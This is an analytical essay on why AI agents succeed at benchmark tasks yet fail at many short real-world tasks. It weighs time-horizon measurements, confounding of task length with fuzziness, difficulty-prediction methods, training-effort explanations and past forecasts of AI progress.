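Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google data showing that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The models didn't necessarily fail at those changes, since steering can be as little as telling an agent which of two designs the team prefers, which even a better programmer would need to be told.

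### Do agents work reliably for only minutes?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's data to argue that charts of time horizons are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates he compares these with are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such estimates would predict.

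Those six and nine hours come from a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure them. The table's figures for real work are easier to check. They come from fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates OpenAI published for each month. The fit treats tasks in the two ranges as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale.

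| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

This rough calculation supports Naam on both points. The 80% horizon comes out at 16 minutes and has hardly grown, although it is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in the two ranges. But the 50% horizon grew quickly, doubling about every five months, though this is slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its newest tasks.

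Part of the gap between results on benchmarks and on real jobs comes from whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues timed people who had relevant expertise but were new to the particular project, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders to repair METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates of task length refer to its own researchers, a two-hour task there might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts that insiders may be up to ten times faster, but replies that the gaps are much larger. He is right at 80% success, where he finds a 33-fold gap. Dividing that by 5 to 18 still leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times.

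METR's estimate of the task length at which the best public models succeed 50% of the time is as high as 27 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Insiders' greater speed could account for all or nearly all of the difference. The main disagreement is therefore about why agents fail at so many short tasks.

Ambiguous requests are one plausible reason, because a few impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent follows the October curve on clear requests, but one request in ten is impossible because it is too vague or depends on a broken tool. Its 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to about six, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 2.2 hours to 1.6. If the share of impossible requests stayed constant while models improved, the 80% horizon would also grow slowly.

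Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But the calculation shows that the size of the correction matters a good deal. Whether to make one is also debatable. A good colleague asks what a vague request means, so an agent that guesses wrongly has failed at part of the job. Leaving out vague requests measures technical ability better, but is a worse guide to how the agent would do as an employee.

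Selective delegation could distort the figures in either direction. If researchers delegate only tasks they expect an agent to manage, the agent will look better than it is. As agents improve, researchers may try harder tasks, which hides the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and researchers delegate only the easy ones. If those rates rise to 85% and 40%, and researchers start to delegate equal numbers of both, the measured success rate falls from 80% to 62.5%. OpenAI can't separate such changes from changes in the models with its data, and it warns that part of the rise since March may come from what researchers chose to delegate.

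Horizons vary greatly between fields. Epoch AI gives the example of chess, in which computers in the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. METR's tasks and OpenAI's daily work may also differ in this way, so both sets of measurements could be right despite the large gap between them.

Naam's comparison gives good reason not to leave an agent alone with a nine-hour job just because a benchmark puts its 80% horizon at nine hours. It is much weaker evidence that agents are less capable than benchmarks suggest, partly because it has no human baseline. In METR's data, people have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half but an 80% horizon of less than four minutes. Epoch AI attributes many of the human failures to missing expertise, interruptions, boredom and a pay scheme that rewarded quick guesses, so the four-minute figure doesn't show that skilled programmers can't be trusted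 with an afternoon's work.

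## Telling the explanations apart

Most real jobs are both long and fuzzy, and many also depend on facts the agent doesn't have, so a low score on them could have several explanations. Statisticians call two possible causes confounded when they tend to occur together. An invented example shows how much confounding can distort a comparison.

Suppose an agent's success rate depends only on a task's length and clarity. It falls by 20 percentage points if the task is long and by 40 if the task is unclear. An evaluator collects 100 short tasks, of which 90 are clear, and 100 long ones, of which only 10 are clear.

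| | Clear | Fuzzy | Average in this collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Long | 70% | 30% | 34% |

Length lowers scores by 20 points, but an evaluator who recorded only length would estimate 52. The other 32 points come from fuzziness, which lowers scores by 40 points and is present in 90% of the long tasks but only 10% of the short ones, a difference of 80 percentage points (80% of 40 is 32). An evaluator who recorded only fuzziness would overestimate its effect too, at 56 points instead of 40, because clear tasks average 88% and fuzzy ones 32%. The two estimates add up to 108 points, although turning a short, clear task into a long, fuzzy one lowers scores by only 60.

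Comparing tasks that differ in only one respect would help separate the explanations, but this collection has just 10 short fuzzy tasks and 10 long clear ones. With one attempt per task, the estimated drop in success on long tasks would have a standard error of about 11 points, so a true drop of 20 points could easily be measured as 9 or 31. With 50 tasks for each of the four combinations of length and clarity, the standard error would be about 6 points. The most informative tasks are therefore the unusual combinations, such as a long proof that a computer can check or a one-line slogan that has to please a client.

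Real collections can also have few tasks of a given length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set took people between one and four hours, even though the time horizons of the leading models of 2025 fell in that range. With so few tasks, the results depend a good deal on which kinds are included.

### Comparing tasks of similar length

Comparing tasks of the same general kind is one way to reduce confounding. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families. It measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution, scaled within each family from 0 for the shortest task to 1 for the longest. Tasks that were longer relative to others in their family had lower success rates. This can't be because some families have tasks that are both longer and harder than those in other families. But the longer tasks within a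 family may also be harder in other ways, and *InteractiveWorld* doesn't claim that length is the cause.

The result also depends on how length is measured. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, points out that the time a person takes on a task includes waiting. A person may need an hour to compile a large program, but an agent only has to type the right command and wait. The number of commands in the correct plan predicted failure better than the time people took.

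The time a task takes a person is an even weaker guide to its difficulty for agents when the task involves looking at a screen. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, agents found 76% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours hard, but also 44% of those that take less than half an hour. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the demands of perception and interaction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found much shorter horizons for computer use than for programming, and mentions that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures on the original OSWorld. For videos, the link between length and difficulty was too weak for METR to estimate a horizon.

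If length were all that mattered, no other feature would help predict success among tasks of equal length. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tests this idea. GPT-5.4 examined each of METR's longer tasks and rated it on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether known methods were enough, and whether the task would split into much shorter pieces. The analyst then calculated how far four models' success rates differed from those predicted by their time-horizon curves, and looked for features that correlated with the differences.

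Only one feature, whether known methods were enough for the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. The analyst still thinks that models are much better at some software tasks than others. From reading the models' logs, they guess that models do best when a task resembles their training or when they can improve a solution in small steps.

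The null result is weak evidence that these features don't matter. A computer scores every METR task in this set, so even the fuzziest are fairly clear. The method also attributes to length any effect that length shares with another feature. In the invented example, it would first attribute a 52-point drop to length, then a drop of only 14 points to fuzziness, when the true figure for fuzziness is 40. Estimating both effects together avoids this problem if the collection has enough of the unusual combinations.

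### Rating what a task demands

A more ambitious method describes each task by the abilities it requires and each model by the abilities it has. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

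A logic puzzle might score 4 for the logical reasoning it demands and 0 for understanding other people. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning, the profile predicts that it will fail the puzzle because the puzzle demands too much logical reasoning.

The last two scales, "volume" and "atypicality", correspond to two of the five explanations. Volume rises when a question contains more work of the same difficulty. Ten simple additions are harder to get all right than one, though none requires more mathematics. Atypicality measures how unusual a question is, which helps show whether a model may have succeeded by remembering something similar. The scales don't cover seeing or grasping, because the questions are all text. They also can't measure fuzziness or missing information, because every question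 has an answer a computer can grade and normally includes the information needed to solve it.

Volume and atypicality also tend to be high when other demands are high, so the confounding remains. A model with tools may not need an ability it lacks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of a program that keeps track of objects no longer in view, so that the model doesn't have to.

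Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, included the harness when they adapted a method from school testing to coding agents. If *m* is the model's ability, *h* is the contribution of the harness and *d* is the difficulty of the task, the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*m* + *h* − *d*)))

The chance is 50% when the agent's combined ability equals the difficulty *d*. Ge and colleagues used the problem description, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution to estimate *d* for a task that no agent had tried. Predictions based on the description alone were worse on all four benchmarks. So some of what makes these tasks hard may not be visible in the request the agent receives, although the researchers note that their results can't settle what causes the difficulty.

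### How well these methods predict failure

Most of these studies report AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Perfect prediction gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 when the method predicts for one model at a time, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

When a study pools many agents, even an uninformative prediction of task difficulty can score well, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, assigned the same difficulty to all 5,230 tasks in their collection and still got an AUC of 0.715. They therefore prefer a rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of difficulty with the actual one and is zero for random guesses.

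| Study | Measure | New tasks from familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AUC (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Ge and colleagues | AUC | 0.76–0.84 (baseline 0.66–0.73) | 0.70–0.74 (baseline 0.57–0.64) |
| Krsteski and Meyer | Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.23 |

All three methods do worse on new benchmarks, though a company would need them most when considering an agent for a new kind of work. A rank correlation of 0.23 means that the predicted order accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the actual order. Zhou and colleagues' method also lost more accuracy on reasoning models. Its AUC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model they tested, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. They think this is partly because the benchmarks contained too few very hard questions, and that shortage is probably a bigger problem with the models of late 2026.

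When a method gets a task's difficulty wrong, the task may be faulty or models may have seen it in training. On SWE-bench Verified, Krsteski and Meyer's method gave two repairs to the web framework Django the same near-average difficulty, but agents succeeded at one only 9% of the time and at the other 72% of the time. An audit by OpenAI had already found that the first task's description left out necessary information, and OpenAI had found signs that models had seen the second in training. The audit also found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of 138 tasks that models often failed, so a failure that looks like a lack of ability can come from a faulty task.

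### One change at a time

Even accurate predictions wouldn't show why models fail, because a feature can predict failure without causing it. Ge and colleagues suggest making versions of a task that differ in only one respect. The table applies this idea to the five explanations.

| Explanation | Change only this | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved skills | Replace the picture with an exact description in words or numbers | Most failures disappear |
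| Length | Add more steps of a kind the model already does well | Success falls anyway |
| No clear test | Train on the same assignments with a more reliable reward | The model improves much faster |
| Missing information | Give the model the facts it lacked | Most failures disappear |
| Long tail | Vary how many examples of the case the training data contain | Success rises with the number of examples |

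Researchers have made some of these changes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of easy sums. Accuracy fell as the series went on, though models that reasoned first did much better. Shi and colleagues gave agents the bank documents each task required, which removed about a fifth of the failures.

It is hard to change only one thing, however. Supplying the right documents also shortens the task, because the agent no longer has to search for them, so some of the improvement may come from the shorter length. Replacing a picture with words can show that a model has trouble seeing, but not that evolution is the reason. To show that, researchers would have to train a model on equal numbers of examples of a skill that evolved long ago and a recent one, and check whether the older skill takes longer to learn.

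The tests of fuzziness and rarity both require training a model, which is expensive and possible for outsiders only with open models. Missing information is easier to test. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), an agent has to question a simulated customer's staff to find the customer's real problem, and then improve a working system. An evaluator could rerun each task with the staff's answers in the brief. The agents' success or failure would then show whether their difficulty lay in asking the right questions or in using the answers.

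### Is training effort behind all five?

The five explanations are about the nature of tasks. A rival explanation is that models are good at whatever developers train them for and bad at the rest. This could explain why the five kinds of task are hard, since each is difficult or unattractive to train for. Good records of grasping are scarce, long tasks are expensive to practise, fuzzy tasks have no reliable reward, private records are unavailable to developers, and rare cases provide few examples.

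Andrej Karpathy attributes jaggedness to two causes in remarks quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Developers train heavily on tasks with checkable rewards, so models improve fastest at these. Models' abilities also depend on which training data the labs choose, which is partly chance and leaves users "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing." For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which he attributes to the data OpenAI chose to include.

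The first cause largely repeats the explanation about fuzzy tasks. The second adds to that explanation, because it implies that a model can be good at one task and bad at another that is just as easy to check, only because somebody added data for the first. We could not infer anything about the nature of either task from such a gap.

Both causes fit Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated in mathematics and programming but not on WeirdML V2, which developers had probably trained for less. On the measures that accelerated, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But Epoch AI also points out that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation per answer. The effects of these changes can't be separated either, so the study doesn't show that training effort produced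 the acceleration.

The same problem affects more recent evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warns that its index consists of easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Such an index can't show whether models are also improving faster at tasks that developers train on less.

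Several weaknesses have shrunk soon after a benchmark drew attention to them. The best scores on ClockBench and ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose steeply within about a year of each test's release. hsu.cy (2025) quotes Karpathy's complaint that teams at AI companies inevitably build training environments close to what benchmarks measure. But developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't be sure that training on similar tasks caused either rise. The jigsaw experiment is better evidence that such training helps, because researchers trained models on jigsaws and then measured the improvement.

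Developers' purchases also suggest where training effort goes. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that companies sell AI developers copies of well-known websites, where agents can practise tasks such as ordering a meal. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Other suppliers sell environments based on office software such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. If training effort is what matters, agents should improve faster at using such software than at office work that is just as easy to check but for which nobody has built an environment.

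### What the effort account rules out

The claim that models are good at what developers train them for can explain any result if the only evidence of training is the result itself. If a model reads clocks well, developers must have trained it on clocks, and if it reads them badly, they must not have done so. To test the account, one has to measure effort separately, for example by the number of training examples or the money spent on practice environments. It then rules out three things:

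- fast improvement at a task that is unlike anything developers trained the model on;
- little or no improvement after a large training effort;
- a lasting difference between two tasks that received the same effort.

The first explanation is difficult to judge because nobody has a good measure of how similar two tasks are. In the esoteric language Whitespace, GPT-5.4 went from solving no problems to solving all of them when researchers let it experiment freely. They did not train it further, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained it much on such a rare language. A supporter could plausibly reply that OpenAI had trained it to write programs and learn from error messages, and that this was enough. But if training on Python counts as training for Whitespace, we can no longer use the explanation to predict which programming tasks a model will fail at.

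Driving is a better test of the second explanation, although driverless cars are not language models. In its comparison of fields, METR estimated a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system, compared with about three months for a set of competition mathematics problems. Car companies have worked on self-driving for many years and recorded enormous amounts of driving. Effort alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a system improves, though METR's measures for the two fields are only roughly comparable.

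Missing information doesn't fit the account well either. Training can teach a model to ask better questions, but it can't supply the fact that the pressure gauge in a particular factory sticks at 3 bar.

The third prediction would be the most useful to test. Researchers could choose two tasks at which a model is equally weak, one with an exact test and one that only people can judge, and spend the same amount on training for each. If effort were all that mattered, the model would improve about equally at both. If it improved much more at the checkable task, the nature of the task would matter too. Checkable tasks would be easier to train on, so developers would train on them more and also gain more from each dollar.

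### Newman's list from 2025

Explanations should also be judged by what they predicted. In early 2025 Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, consulted experts and listed six abilities that AI seemed to lack. He gave no dates or thresholds, so scoring the list requires some judgement. The table compares his list with evidence from 2026.

| Missing in early 2025 | State in 2026 | Explanation that fits best |
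|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of a complex project | Much better in programming; in June the best model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks in simulated office projects | No clear test |
| Noticing that a plan isn't working | About a third of agents that needed help kept trying until their budget ran out | None clearly |
| Learning on the job | Agents can learn from their own notes, but their weights stay fixed | Missing information |
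| Using large stores of information | The best agent completed 25.5% of tasks at the invented bank in March, and 39.7% with the right documents supplied | Missing information, in part |
| Judgement | Better than experts at choosing experiments; only borderline at designing evaluations | No clear test |
| Creativity and insight | New proofs in mathematics, but still weak prose by some accounts | No clear test |

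The explanation about fuzzy tasks fits the evidence best. Newman treated judgement and creativity as single abilities, but models improved much more where somebody could measure the result. He nearly predicted this, since he attributed AI's rapid gains on benchmarks to training being much simpler when results can be measured. But the training-effort explanation predicts the same pattern, because developers train most on measurable tasks, so we can't tell from the list which of the two is right.

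The length explanation predicts less well. It correctly implies that complex projects are difficult, but it doesn't predict that agents would manage long programming jobs before much shorter office tasks. The second row doesn't clearly favour any explanation. Mineault and colleagues' idea that people rarely record such thoughts would fit, but giving agents a tool for requesting help solved most of the problem, and a lasting lack of an ability should have been harder to fix. Newman's example of a support specialist, who has to know when to escalate a problem, now looks easier than he expected.

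A list of weaknesses will also eventually look outdated. Newman chose things that AI did badly, so almost any change would be an improvement. An explanation therefore deserves credit only if it predicts which items will improve first.

Newman quoted Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip. One reader, a mathematician, objected that a person who proved such a conjecture would have to manage complexity, exercise judgement, learn and have new ideas, all of which are on Newman's list. The reader added that AI might instead succeed by a more brute-force method, as it had in chess. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has a proof of it in Lean, where a computer checks every step. Yet models still have trouble with several items on the list in ordinary work. Either the proof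 didn't require these abilities of AI as it would have of a person, or models have them in mathematics and not elsewhere. Either way, "lacks judgement" is too general to predict which tasks a model will fail at.

### Forecasts with dates

Extrapolating task length gave the right direction but too slow a pace. When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of 59 minutes and the doubling time was about seven months. At that pace, three doublings would have brought the horizon to about eight hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate in November 2026 was up to 27 hours, although on different tasks. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Newman argued that METR's study provided little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Faster growth since then has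 weakened that evidence, but his broader point still holds because these horizons measure well-defined tasks and most jobs include other kinds.

Erdil forecast that AI would take over mathematics and software well before plumbing and surgery. That has held so far, but the explanation about checkable tasks would have predicted the same order.

Explanations based on unfamiliar cases have done less well. In April 2026 Metz wrote that AI systems are not good at planning ahead, generating new ideas or handling tasks they haven't seen before, because they reproduce patterns in their data. He cited ARC-AGI-3 as a test that the leading systems failed. By November the best score on it in the standard harness was 81.2%. Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise, but anyone who expected the weakness to last because models only reproduce patterns would have been wrong about this test.

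Some forecasts are still open. Newman quotes Dario Amodei's guess that a model able to do everything a person can do, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, would arrive in 2026 or 2027. It had not arrived by November 2026, when the best agent matched freelancers on 41.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Karpathy expected slower progress, telling Patel in late 2025 that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and that it "just feels like a decade" to him. Nobody can check his forecast until about 2035, and only if people agree beforehand on what would count as solving the problems.
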